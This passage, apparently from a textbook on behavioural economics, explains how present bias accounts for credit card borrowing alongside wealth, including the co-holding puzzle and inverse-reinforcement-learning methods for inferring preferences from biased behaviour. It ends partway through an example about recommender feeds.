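A patient household might still borrow because its income is low this year or its children are young. To allow for this, Laibson and colleagues simulated households from age 20 to 90 at most, using a model with these parts:

- **Family.** Each household has two adults, plus a number of children and adult dependants that changes with age. Survival rates come from official life tables.
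- **Income.** Earnings rise early in working life and vary from year to year, with some shocks that last and others that don't. Retirement comes at 61, 63 or 65, depending on education.
- **Savings and card debt.** Liquid savings earn 3.75% a year after tax and inflation. Card debt costs 11.75%, about two points below the actual rate, partly to allow for debts that bankruptcy wipes out. The credit limit is 30% of average annual income at that age.
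- **Illiquid wealth.** The household can buy an asset, something like a house, that provides benefits worth 5% of its value each year. It can never sell the asset, so it can't use it to get through a bad year.
- **Preferences.** θ is 2, and the household values leaving a bequest. It is either exponential or a sophisticated planner with β = 0.7.

The computer works out each household's choices by backward induction. The researchers chose δ separately for each level of education, so that simulated households in their fifties had the same median ratio of wealth to income as real ones. For high-school graduates, this ratio was 3.2, and matching it took a long-run discount rate of 5.6% without present bias and 4.4% with it. Both versions of the model therefore produce realistic retirement wealth, and the test is how many households borrow on cards:

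| Education | Exponential | β = 0.7 | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 22% | 60% | 68% |
| High-school graduates | 21% | 58% | 70% |
| College graduates | 28% | 49% | 53% |
| All households with cards | 23% | 55% | 63% |

The exponential version predicts far too little borrowing. It also gets the order of the education groups wrong, with college graduates borrowing most in the simulation but least in the survey. Changing one assumption at a time didn't help much. The researchers tried different credit card interest rates, let households go bankrupt or sell the illiquid asset, and varied θ, but the share of high-school graduates who borrowed in the exponential version stayed between 15% and 27%.

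Present bias doesn't explain all of the borrowing, especially among wealthier households. Half of the wealthiest quarter of high-school graduates in their forties were borrowing on credit cards. The model predicts 24% with present bias (β = 0.7) and 2% without it.

### Why a present-biased household both borrows and saves

With quasi-hyperbolic weights, the average annual discount rate depends on how far ahead the consequences lie. For a benefit τ years away it is

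−ln(δ) − ln(β)/τ

If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95, the average annual discount rate, continuously compounded, is 41% for a benefit one year away, 12% at five years and 6% at 30 years. The rate falls because β applies only once, however long the delay. Card debt mostly trades off this year against the next few, while a house provides benefits for decades. A household can therefore be willing to borrow at 14% and still be patient enough to buy a house.

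How much a household has in the bank also matters. For a sophisticated planner with only liquid savings, Laibson and colleagues show that the discount factor between this year and the next is in effect

mβδ + (1 − m)δ

where m is the share of an extra dollar that she would spend at once next year. If she would spend all of it, the factor is 0.665, which is again a rate of 41%. If she would spend only a tenth, it is about 0.92, a rate of 8%. The reason is that next year she will undervalue whatever she leaves for later, so from today's point of view each dollar she saves next year is worth more than a dollar she spends.

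People with little in the bank tend to spend most of any extra money, so they behave very impatiently. But a sophisticated planner has a reason to keep little in the bank, because illiquid wealth, such as a house or a pension, is harder for her to spend later and so acts as a form of commitment. A house also provides somewhere to live, unlike a contract that only imposes a penalty, so buying one is poor evidence that the buyer foresees a conflict with her later self.

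A naive planner can end up with the same combination of wealth and debt. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain how in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*. In a good year, she puts spare money into the illiquid asset because it pays slightly more than a savings account and she doesn't expect to need the money soon. She then spends more than she planned and has to borrow on her card.

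### Estimating β from sixteen statistics

The 2001 model assumed a β of 0.7. Laibson and colleagues later estimated β, δ and θ together, this time treating households as naive. They used surveys from 1995 to 2013 and studied cardholding households whose head had finished high school but not college. The model had to match sixteen statistics, in which debt and wealth are multiples of average annual income at each age:

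| Age | Share borrowing on cards | Average card debt | Average wealth of card borrowers | Average wealth of other cardholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 64% | 0.11 | 1.22 | 1.66 |
| 31–40 | 63% | 0.10 | 1.87 | 2.80 |
| 41–50 | 59% | 0.11 | 3.38 | 4.61 |
| 51–60 | 50% | 0.10 | 4.65 | 8.07 |

The card borrowers in their fifties have wealth worth more than four years' income. Most of it is in homes, retirement accounts and vehicles.

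To estimate the parameters, the researchers pick trial values of β, δ and θ and simulate the lives of 10,000 households. They calculate the same sixteen statistics for the simulated households and compare them with those for real households. The error is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the sampling variance of the real statistic, so precisely measured statistics count for more. They repeat this with other values until they find the ones with the smallest error.

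The best-fitting values are a β of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.11, a δ of 0.99 and a θ of 1.9. The overall error is 77. If β is fixed at 1, the best δ is 0.96 and the error rises to 760. This exponential version predicts that only 26–31% of households borrow on cards, depending on age, and it predicts too little wealth for households in their fifties.

A simplified calculation shows how the estimates fit both kinds of behaviour. Assume that an extra dollar of spending is worth the same to a household in every year. The household can borrow $100 to spend now and repay $111 next year. It can also give up $100 of spending to buy a share of a house that provides $5 of benefits a year for 30 years, then sell the share for $100.

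| Discounting | Cost today of repaying $111 next year | Value today of the share of a house | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 4% a year | $107 | $117 | Invests but doesn't borrow |
| Exponential, 18% a year | $94 | $28 | Borrows but doesn't invest |
| β = 0.53, δ = 0.99 | $58 | $107 | Willing to do either |

In the full model an extra dollar is worth more in a lean year, so households tend to invest when their income is high and borrow when it is low.

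Separating β from δ requires both kinds of data. When Laibson and colleagues left out the card statistics, the estimate of β rose to 0.76. When they left out the wealth statistics, it fell to 0.48, and the simulated households saved too little. Lowering either parameter makes households borrow more and save less, but δ has a relatively larger effect on long-term wealth.

A formal test rejects even the present-biased version of the model. The test statistic is 97, and a correct model would produce a value above 27.7 only 1% of the time. Any model this simple would probably fail to match sixteen precise statistics exactly. But the standard error of 0.11 assumes that the model is right, so the uncertainty about β is larger than that. Under most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried, the estimate of β was between 0.3 and 0.8, and one way of weighting the sixteen statistics gave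 0.17.

They also estimated β for other levels of education, although they had designed the model for high-school graduates, and found 0.69 for people without a high-school diploma and 0.79 for college graduates. The estimate for college graduates has a standard error of 0.22, so it is compatible with no present bias. The differences between the groups are too uncertain to show that more educated people are less present-biased.

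### How the estimate depends on interest rates and beliefs

The estimate of β depends heavily on the gap between the cost of card debt and the return on illiquid wealth. Laibson and colleagues use a card rate of 10.6%, which is the average rate that banks reported, minus inflation and an allowance for bankruptcy. Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante had earlier explained card borrowing without present bias, using a card rate of 6% and a return of 6.3% on illiquid wealth. The table shows what happens to β as the assumptions move from the first set of rates to the second, with no bequest motive in any row:

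| Card rate | Return on illiquid wealth | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.59 |
| 8.3% | 5.6% | 0.78 |
| 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.94 |
| 6.0% | 6.3% | 1.04 |

(The return on liquid savings also falls, from 2% to −1.5%.) In the last row, a household loses nothing by carrying card debt while it builds up wealth, so doing both does not show that its preferences conflict.

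The higher card rate has better support because Laibson and colleagues took it from data and let β adjust. Kaplan and Violante chose their rate so that their model would produce a realistic amount of borrowing. Small errors in the higher rate also have little effect on β, since changing only the card rate to 9% or 12% gave a β of 0.50 or 0.54.

But households may not know the true rates. The exponential model's error falls from 760 to 148 if it assumes that households expect illiquid wealth to earn 10% a year when it actually earns 5%. That is still worse than the present-biased model, though much closer. Such households would be mistaken about investment returns, and would want to borrow less if someone corrected them. An observer who assumed that they knew the true return would attribute some of this mistake to present bias.

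The savers may instead be patient and the borrowers impatient. Laibson and colleagues tested this by letting the exponential discount factor δ vary between households, which reduced the error only to 364. The impatient households in the model borrowed but didn't save. In the best-fitting case, card borrowers in their fifties had wealth of only 2.4 times average income, about half the real figure.

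We can learn little from the data about whether households foresee their own present bias. With θ fixed at 2, the estimated β is 0.53 if they are naive and 0.57 if they are sophisticated, although the sophisticated version is harder to compute reliably. Peter Maxted has proved that naive and sophisticated planners make the same consumption choices in a similar model with liquid and illiquid assets, as they do in the three-period example with logarithmic utility.

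The estimate of 0.53 is also hard to compare with the 0.83 that Augenblick and Rabin found for transcription work, because "the present" lasts a whole year in the life-cycle model. Simulating shorter periods would take too much computing. Laibson and colleagues expect that with shorter periods, a β closer to 1 could produce the same borrowing. Other estimates from people's everyday decisions vary widely. A study of what low-income taxpayers did with their refunds gave a β of 0.34, and a study of when low-income taxpayers filed their returns gave 0.86.

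### Card debt alongside money in the bank

Present bias can explain why a household has both a card balance and a house, but it is much harder to explain why a household would keep a card balance when it has enough money in the bank to pay it off. Suppose a woman owes $2,000 at 14% and has $2,000 in an account that pays no interest. Paying off the card would save her $280 a year, and she could borrow the money again if she needed it. She could then spend at least as much at every date, so she should pay it off whatever her β and δ.

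Economists often call this second puzzle co-holding. *A Debt Puzzle* cites estimates that about a third of households had card debt and more than a month's income in liquid savings. Both life-cycle models rule out this combination by assumption. Laibson and colleagues acknowledge that whatever causes co-holding may also cause some of the borrowing in their data. If so, their estimate of β would attribute too much of the borrowing to present bias.

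One explanation, modeled by Irina Telyukova and Randall Wright, is that people need money in the bank for expenses they can't put on a card. If the woman used her savings to pay off the card and then had to pay her rent in cash, she might have to withdraw cash on the card, often at a higher rate and with interest from the first day. *Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, supports this with payment diaries in which borrowers pay bills from their bank deposits. A related explanation is that people fear they couldn't borrow again after paying off the debt, because the bank might cut their credit limit.

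Carol Bertaut, Michael Haliassos and Michael Reiter suggested that people may leave the debt unpaid to control their spending. In their model, a household is made up of an accountant, who decides how much of the card bill to pay, and a less patient shopper, who uses the card. They can be two people or two sides of one person. If the card has a limit of $3,000 and a balance of $2,000, the shopper can spend only $1,000. Paying off the balance would let the shopper spend $3,000. The accountant may therefore prefer to pay $280 a year in interest and keep the savings where the shopper can't reach them.

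Short-term shocks could also leave people with both debt and savings for a while, either directly or by distracting them from their finances. Gathergood and Olafsson tested this in *The Coholding Puzzle* with daily bank records from Iceland, where people mostly borrow through overdrafts at about 12% interest. People had both an overdraft and money in another account on 15% of days. Half of these spells lasted ten days or less, and the amounts were usually worth less than 15 days' spending. The spells were no more likely to start after someone lost a job, lost income or had a health problem.

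Gathergood and Olafsson found instead that people were more likely to use overdrawn accounts for gambling, alcohol and fuel than for other purchases, and more likely to use accounts with money in them for durable goods. This suggests that people mentally assign some kinds of spending to borrowed money, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that this causes co-holding. Spells of ten days seem too short to be a deliberate way of restraining a shopper. But the cash explanation hardly applies to Icelandic overdrafts, so the results can't rule it out for American credit cards.

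*Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2025) studies an experiment in which a bank encouraged 3.1 million customers to save. The customers who responded most spent less and raised their savings by 4.9%, or about $206 a month after adjusting for local prices. Their card debt didn't change, even though they now had more money to repay it. Medina and Pagel conclude that this fits people who keep both savings and debt to control themselves or their partners. Gathergood and Olafsson, discussing an earlier version of the paper, took the experiment as evidence that people think of savings and debts as separate accounts.

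Some co-holding seems to have nothing to do with time preference. *Intra-household Frictions, Anchoring, and the Credit Card Debt Puzzle* (Vihriälä, 2025) finds that couples co-hold 42% more, relative to income, when their finances are counted together than when each partner's are counted separately. The difference arises when one partner has savings and the other has debt. Among individuals, 59% of co-holding comes from people who regularly pay at or near the minimum on their card bill. They may treat the minimum as a suggested payment.

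### Evidence about individual borrowers

A life-cycle estimate describes a large group of households, so a β of 0.53 may be wrong for nearly every household in it. In 2010, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger looked for a link between present bias and card debt in individuals by having people choose between sooner and later payments, then matching their answers to their credit reports and tax returns. People who made present-biased choices were more likely to have card debt and owed more, even after controlling for income and access to credit. But any shortage of cash that these controls missed could still explain both the choices and the debt.

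Kuchler and Pagel (2018), in *Sticking to Your Plan*, studied users of an online financial service who had made their own plans to pay off card debt, many of whom failed to keep to these plans. They measured each user's short-run impatience by how much spending rose after payday, rather than by choices between payments. In their model, a sophisticated planner's spending rises less after payday when she has more money available, while a naive planner's rises just as much. Comparing paydays when the same user had more or less money therefore shows which kind of planner the user is.

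The plans provided a check on this classification. Among sophisticated users, those with higher measured impatience paid off less debt. Sophisticated users' plans also predicted their actual repayments better than naive users' plans did, as one would expect from people who understand their own behaviour. Spending can rise after payday for other reasons, such as bills falling due, but those reasons alone would not as easily explain why some people's plans were more accurate.

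These plans are the most direct evidence here of a conflict between earlier and later preferences, because we can compare what people intended with what they did. As with other changes of mind, though, unexpected expenses may explain why some users departed from their plans. Users also risked nothing by making an optimistic plan.

### From household finances to what people want

An adviser who inferred a discount rate from these households' finances could reach very different conclusions about how much the future matters to them. The table shows what a benefit worth 1,000 in 20 years would be worth today:

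| What the adviser assumes | Value today |
|---|---|
| Exponential discounting at 18%, to match the card debt | 37 |
| Exponential discounting at 5%, to match the retirement wealth | 377 |
| β = 0.53 and δ = 0.99, judged by present preferences | 433 |
| The same estimates, judged by the long-run criterion | 818 |

The first assumption is the easiest to reject, because it implies that people with several years' income in homes and pensions would rather have spent most of it. People also make plans to repay their card debt and then don't keep to them, which is fairly good evidence that many households would like to have less of it. How much less is far more uncertain, because it depends on β and on whether the long-run criterion is the right one.

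The life-cycle estimates fit sophisticated and naive households about equally well, so it is unclear whether households want their wealth to be hard to reach. If a law made it easier to withdraw money from pensions, sophisticated households would lose a restriction they had partly chosen, while naive ones might welcome the change and then save less than they intended.

Even advice to pay off a credit card from savings depends on why the household has both the debt and the savings. If the woman who owes $2,000 has been paying the minimum out of habit, paying off the card would save her $280 a year. If she has left the debt there to limit her own spending, she might pay it off, then run up another $2,000 on the card and have no savings left.

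## Inferring preferences and bias together

An adviser seldom knows in advance why someone like the woman with the $2,000 card balance behaves as she does. One approach, called Bayesian inverse planning, is to list many possible combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases and calculate how well each would explain what she did. It is "inverse" because it reverses planning, in which a person works out what to do from what she wants. The adviser gets a probability for each combination, and so doesn't have to choose one behavioural model before seeing the data.

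### The procedure

The observer first defines a set of possible people and gives each a prior probability. Each possible person has a reward function, beliefs about the world, a discount parameter k, a noise parameter α and a way of planning. For each one, the observer calculates the probability of every action in the record and multiplies these probabilities together to get the likelihood. The observer then multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

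Suppose a woman buys the gym membership and then goes home. The observer knows that membership costs her 1, that exercise costs her 16 and that α is 1. The later benefit of exercise is either 10 or 30. She may not discount at all, or she may be a naive or a sophisticated planner with weights 1/(1+t). That makes six possible women, each with a prior of one in six:

| Possible woman | Likelihood of buying, then going home | Probability after one month | Probability after three such months |
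|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, benefit 10 | 0.27 | 17% | 9% |
| No discounting, benefit 30 | 0.0000008 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Naive, benefit 10 | 0.26 | 17% | 9% |
| Naive, benefit 30 | 0.50 | 32% | 61% |
| Sophisticated, benefit 10 | 0.27 | 17% | 10% |
| Sophisticated, benefit 30 | 0.28 | 18% | 11% |

When the naive woman with a benefit of 30 considers joining, exercising seems better than going home by −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so she expects to exercise with probability e²/(1 + e²), or 0.88. Buying is then worth −1 + 0.88 × 2 = 0.76, and she buys with probability 0.68. At the door, exercising is worth −1, so she goes home with probability 0.73. The probability that she buys and then goes home is therefore 0.68 × 0.73 = 0.50.

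An observer who considered only the two women who don't discount would put the chance that the benefit is 30 at about three in a million. An observer who considered all six would put it at about 50% after one month and 72% after three. The women with a benefit of 10 remain plausible because noise makes each of them buy a useless membership about a quarter of the time.

### One term separates the naive from the sophisticated

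Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this procedure to people who discount hyperbolically and may also hold false beliefs. Let EU(s, a, d) be the value of taking action a in situation s when that situation is d steps away. Then

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the reward function, s′ is the situation that follows and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. She chooses by the noisy choice rule, using these values. When she acts, d is 0. Both kinds of planner allow for noise in their own future choices, and they differ only in the delay they use to predict a′. A naive planner applies the choice rule to the next situation with a delay of d + 1, as if that situation would still be in the future when she reached it. A sophisticated planner applies it with a delay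 of 0, because by then the situation will be the present. At the gym, the naive woman therefore expects to exercise with probability 0.88, while the sophisticated one correctly gives the probability as 0.27.

The equations also cover people who don't know all the facts. Such a person assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when she observes something, and averages the value of each action over the states she considers possible. The observer has to infer her beliefs too.

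Evans and his colleagues gave every unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid of values and worked through every combination. This is practical for small problems, but the number of combinations multiplies with each new unknown.

### Donuts and the vegetarian café

The test case is a map on which a person walks to lunch. The map has two identical donut stores, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. One donut store is close to the start, and the other is on the shortest route to the café. Each restaurant has an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed one a step later, so the person can find a donut tempting and regret it afterwards.

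In one episode, the person takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into the second donut store on the way. This makes little sense for someone who knows the map and doesn't discount. She would have gone to the first store, which was closer, if she wanted a donut, or kept walking if she preferred the café. In another episode, the person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second donut store.

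Some made-up numbers show how discounting explains both walks. Suppose k is 1, a donut brings 10 on arrival and −9 a step later, and the café brings 10 a step after arrival. The first donut store is two steps from the start, the second is three and the café is five.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second donut store |
|---|---|---|
| First donut store | 10/3 − 9/4 ≈ 1.08 | no longer relevant |
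| Second donut store | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.70 | 10 − 9/2 = 5.5 |
| Café by the short route | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Café by a seven-step detour | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 | no longer relevant |

A naive planner sets off for the café and ends up with a donut, while a sophisticated planner foresees this and takes the detour. Without the detour, she would go straight to the first donut store, because she would end up eating a donut anyway.

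The naive walk also narrows how much she likes the café. Leaving noise aside, the café's utility must be above about 7.6, or she would have gone to the first donut store, and below 22, or she would have walked past the second. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their posterior, where either the person's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than a donut, but not by enough to resist one.

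False beliefs add more possible explanations. If the noodle shop is closed, the person on the long route may have been heading there because she thought it was open, then settled for the café. The observer's estimate of how much she likes noodles then depends on how likely she was to think the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her walk provides no information about how much she likes them.

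In one example, the observer sees a person eat donuts in two episodes and take the detour to the café in a third. Counting meals would suggest that she prefers donuts. A model without time inconsistency would lead to the same conclusion, since it has to treat the detour as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. The detour can outweigh the two donut meals as evidence because it is hard to explain unless she wanted to avoid temptation.

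But 0.59 is close to even odds, and it depends on the priors. It rises if the observer starts out thinking very noisy choices are less likely, because noise is the main alternative explanation for the detour. The example shows that the most frequent choice need not be the most valued one, though three lunches may not be enough to identify which option the person values most.

### Comparing the model with human judges

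The walker is imaginary, so there are no real preferences to check these inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same walks, assuming that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two walks and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Whether the person had given in to temptation or avoided it, they rated temptation highest, above explanations such as a wish for variety or a long walk. However, they had already seen the person go efficiently to the café in two episodes and knew that she had accurate information, both of which favoured temptation.

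In the second experiment, people wrote their own explanations without this help. They wrote 31 for the walk that ended with a donut and 40 for the detour. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency. Some suggested, for example, that the person didn't know the first donut store was open, or liked the second one better. The model ranked the same three explanations highest for each walk. It also gave temptation a lower score than the others, because temptation produces these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

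In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% judged that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each person gave a single answer, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. The 54% is close to the model's 59%, but this comparison is also between the share of people who chose an answer and a degree of confidence in that answer.

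Even perfect agreement with human judgements would show only that the model infers preferences as people do. People could share a mistaken theory of temptation, and a model that matched their judgements would reproduce the mistake. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### What a wrong model costs

Deadlines show more clearly what goes wrong when an observer ignores time inconsistency. Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer wants to infer the reward R for finishing. Finishing later reduces the reward very slightly, so a time-consistent person who cares about the task does it on the first day.

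They compared two observers. The first assumed that she plans optimally apart from noise. After six days of delay, it was very confident that R was below 1, meaning that the task wasn't worth doing to her. When she finished on the last day, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. The second observer also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never became confident that R was below 1.

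To see how much she might care, suppose that R is 10, k is 1 and the reward arrives five days after she does the work. On any day before the deadline, working that day is worth −1 + 10/6 = 0.67, and planning to work the next day is worth −1/2 + 10/7 = 0.93. A naive planner therefore puts the work off until the last day, although before discounting she values the reward ten times as much as she dislikes the work.

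Assuming present bias whenever someone misses a deadline would be equally wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who explained the late nights by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys them.

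Some errors in the behavioural model do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if only α is wrong in the noisy choice rule, and the rest of the model is right, the observer still ranks all courses of action correctly. Suppose the log odds of choosing tea over coffee are 2. With α = 1, tea is better by 2, and with α = 2 it is better by 1. A wrong α multiplies every such difference by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. If the observer instead assumes that the person never makes a mistake, no error in the model is guaranteed to be harmless.

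The inference is far more sensitive to the discount factor. None of the standard models guarantees the right ranking if the observer's γ is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small error in γ can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all courses of action the same way. However close the assumed γ is to the true one, some reward functions lead to an error of at least 0.5.

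The trouble arises when large costs and benefits nearly cancel. Suppose a woman with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 can accept a cost of 950 now for a benefit of 1,005 at the next step. The option is worth 0.95 × 1,005 − 950 = 4.75 to her. An observer works out the 4.75 from her choices and knows the cost, but assumes that γ is 0.96, and so infers a benefit of 954.75/0.96, about 994.5. With her true discount factor, a benefit of that size would make the option worth −5.2. An adviser who later learned the right γ but kept the inferred benefit would therefore tell her to refuse something she wants.

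Small errors in the data can have the same effect. A person who chooses tea 51% of the time slightly prefers it, but an observer who measures 49% will infer the opposite.

These are worst cases. An observer who can rule out reward functions with large, nearly cancelling parts may avoid them, but must be sure that the true reward function isn't one of these. Skalse and Abate did not settle whether the 2024 result extends to hyperbolic discounting. Their later theorems about which reward functions remain possible when the planner is known suggest that it does.

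### How a known bias can help

Mistakes can also help reveal what someone wants. A woman who doesn't discount will join the gym and exercise whenever the later benefit is above 17, so an observer who sees her do both learns only that the benefit is above 17. A naive planner with weights 1/(1+t) joins if the benefit is above 27 and exercises if it is above 32. If she buys the membership but goes home without exercising, an observer who knows that she plans this way and that her choices aren't noisy can infer that the benefit is between 27 and 32. An observer who thought she didn't discount would treat the purchase as a mistake and infer that the benefit is below 16.

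Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this idea in *Human irrationality* using simulations, where they knew the true reward function. They altered the standard equation for optimal planning to produce several kinds of irrational behaviour, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and a form of hyperbolic discounting. They then inferred the reward function from each simulated person's actions. In small random environments, all but one of these kinds of behaviour were, at some setting, more informative about the reward function than fully rational behaviour, if the observer used the correct model and had enough data.

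In a simulation of drivers merging into traffic, the observer had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward function, so the observer typically gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed behaved differently, leaving the road to overtake. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%.

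The advantage disappeared when the observer used the wrong model. Treating systematically irrational people as merely noisy could produce worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming noise.

That last finding is encouraging for anyone who knows that a person is present-biased but not by how much, although it doesn't transfer directly to the people in Evans and colleagues' study. Chan and colleagues simulated a hyperbolic discounter that divides future value by an amount that depends on the value itself instead of the delay, and they didn't simulate separate naive and sophisticated versions. They also didn't study real people, whose biases are mixed and partly unknown.

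### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An observer might use data to learn how a person plans, since a wrong assumption about this can cause serious errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal how a person plans, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks.

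They used a neural network to model the person's planning. In the version with some known rewards, they first trained the network to turn those rewards into the observed behaviour. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards until it reproduced the person's behaviour on the remaining tasks. The simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, as well as overconfident, underconfident and short-sighted planners.

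Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors hurt the inferences more than learning the bias helped, so an exact model with a slightly wrong bias did better. This may be due more to the limits of neural planners in 2019 than to the idea itself, and Shah and colleagues expected their methods to improve as such planners did.

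Obtaining the known rewards would be a harder problem. Even in the transcription experiments, researchers knew the wage but had to estimate how unpleasant each participant found the work.

### Continuous time and two systems

Other researchers changed the behavioural model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) assume the reward function is known and infer the discount function in continuous time. Their data are the moments when a person switches from one action to another. Both actions must be equally good at such a moment, so the method looks for the discount function that makes their values as close as possible.

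Suppose that each day a person can take $100 or wait a day for $110, and that the weight on date t is b/(b + t), with b unknown. Waiting a day multiplies the weight by (b + t)/(b + t + 1). If she starts to wait on day 9, this ratio must be 1/1.1 on that day, which gives b = 1. In two simulated problems, the method's measure of error was low near the true values.

However, this person becomes more patient as time passes, whereas a present-biased person with k = 1 would take the $100 every day. This is because Schultheis and colleagues treat discounting as the risk that everything ends, as in Sozou's explanation of the hyperbola, and that risk gives her no reason to abandon her plans. She planned from the start the changes of action that they call preference reversals, so their method can't detect the inconsistency Strotz described. Cao and colleagues assume exponential discounting in their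 learning algorithm, although their theory is more general.

*Thinking, Fast and Slow* made familiar the idea of two mental systems, a quick, impulsive "system 1" and a slower, reflective "system 2".

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) builds a behavioural model from the two systems in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book. System 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overruling system 1 subtracts ψ from an option's value for each unit of reward that system 1 loses. The donut is then worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person picks the smoothie if ψ is below 2.

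If she chooses today what to have tomorrow, each system discounts the outcome by its own factor. With factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, she picks the smoothie if ψ is below 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with a ψ between 2 and 3.3 therefore eats a donut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

In a simulation on a grid, a person walked around a donut to reach a smoothie, but ate the donut if she started close to it. An observer who assumed she was a single rational planner concluded that she likes donuts, even when given plenty of data and the true discount factors. This observer would choose to give her a donut rather than nothing. Observers with the correct two-system model found that only system 1 likes donuts.

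This can guide an adviser only if system 2's values are the person's true ones, which the paper assumes. Making that assumption is the same kind of choice as setting β to 1, and the objections to the long-run criterion apply to it too.

Despite these alternatives, Skalse and Abate could still write in December 2024 that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed exponential discounting.

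### Checks on a fitted model

The most useful check is to predict choices at delays that the observer didn't use to fit the model. After the woman has bought a membership and gone home three months in a row, the observer gives a 72% chance that her later benefit is 30. Suppose the gym now lets her book a session one step in advance, with no cancellation. If the benefit is 30, both kinds of hyperbolic discounter book with probability 0.88, although they would exercise with probability only 0.27 if they decided at the door. If the benefit is 10, none of the possible women books more than 1% of the time. A booking would therefore raise the probability that the benefit is 30 from 72% to over 99%, and a refusal would lower it to about 24%. The test works only if nothing except the delay differs between the two decisions.

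Naive and sophisticated planners value the booking equally, so we can't tell them apart from the booking, but we can from their forecasts of how often they will exercise when free to decide at the door. If the benefit is 30, a naive planner expects to exercise 88% of the time and a sophisticated one expects 27%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has found the right reward function. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly, and a model with the right goal but a few small errors may do worse. It is better to compare models on the decisions where their predictions differ, such as what she does after reaching the goal. This requires records of the same person over a long period, but many data sets contain only short snapshots of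 many people.

A high estimate of noise is a warning sign if the supposed mistakes all go in the same direction. Noise should sometimes make a person heading for donuts end up at the café. If she only switches towards whatever is closest, the model is probably missing a bias or a false belief.

An observer can also simulate people with known reward functions and see whether the procedure recovers those functions. Some of the simulated people should plan differently from the model, because a procedure that works well when its assumptions hold may fail when they don't. In the two-system simulations, the sophisticated model ranked the options correctly when the data came from naive agents, but the naive model failed on data from sophisticated ones. If the inferences are worse than the prior, the observer would do better to ignore the behaviour.

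Finally, the observer can repeat the analysis with different priors for noise and discounting, and work out what advice follows from each explanation that remains plausible. In the three-lunch example, the probability of 0.59 means that an adviser who always booked the café would go against the person's preference about two times in five, even if the model were right. The adviser could easily ask her where she would like to eat next week.

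## Learning from clicks, viewing and ratings

Most apps that recommend posts, videos or products rank them by predicting how a user will respond to each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 combined predictions of ten kinds of response, such as replying to a tweet, watching a video in it or spending at least two minutes on it. Companies call these responses engagement and treat them as evidence of what the user wants.

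Nearly all of these choices happen at the moment of temptation. When a clip starts to play at midnight, its pleasure is immediate but the lost sleep comes later, so present bias favours watching. Following an account or saving a video for later is closer to an advance choice, but people do this far less often than they view or pause.

### Two orders for the same feed

Suppose a woman has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and an app can show her three videos. Each has an immediate value and a later one:

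| Video | Immediate value | Later value | Value when it appears | Value a day earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clip | 5 | −4 | 5 − 4/2 = 3 | (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 |
| Cooking lesson | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 |
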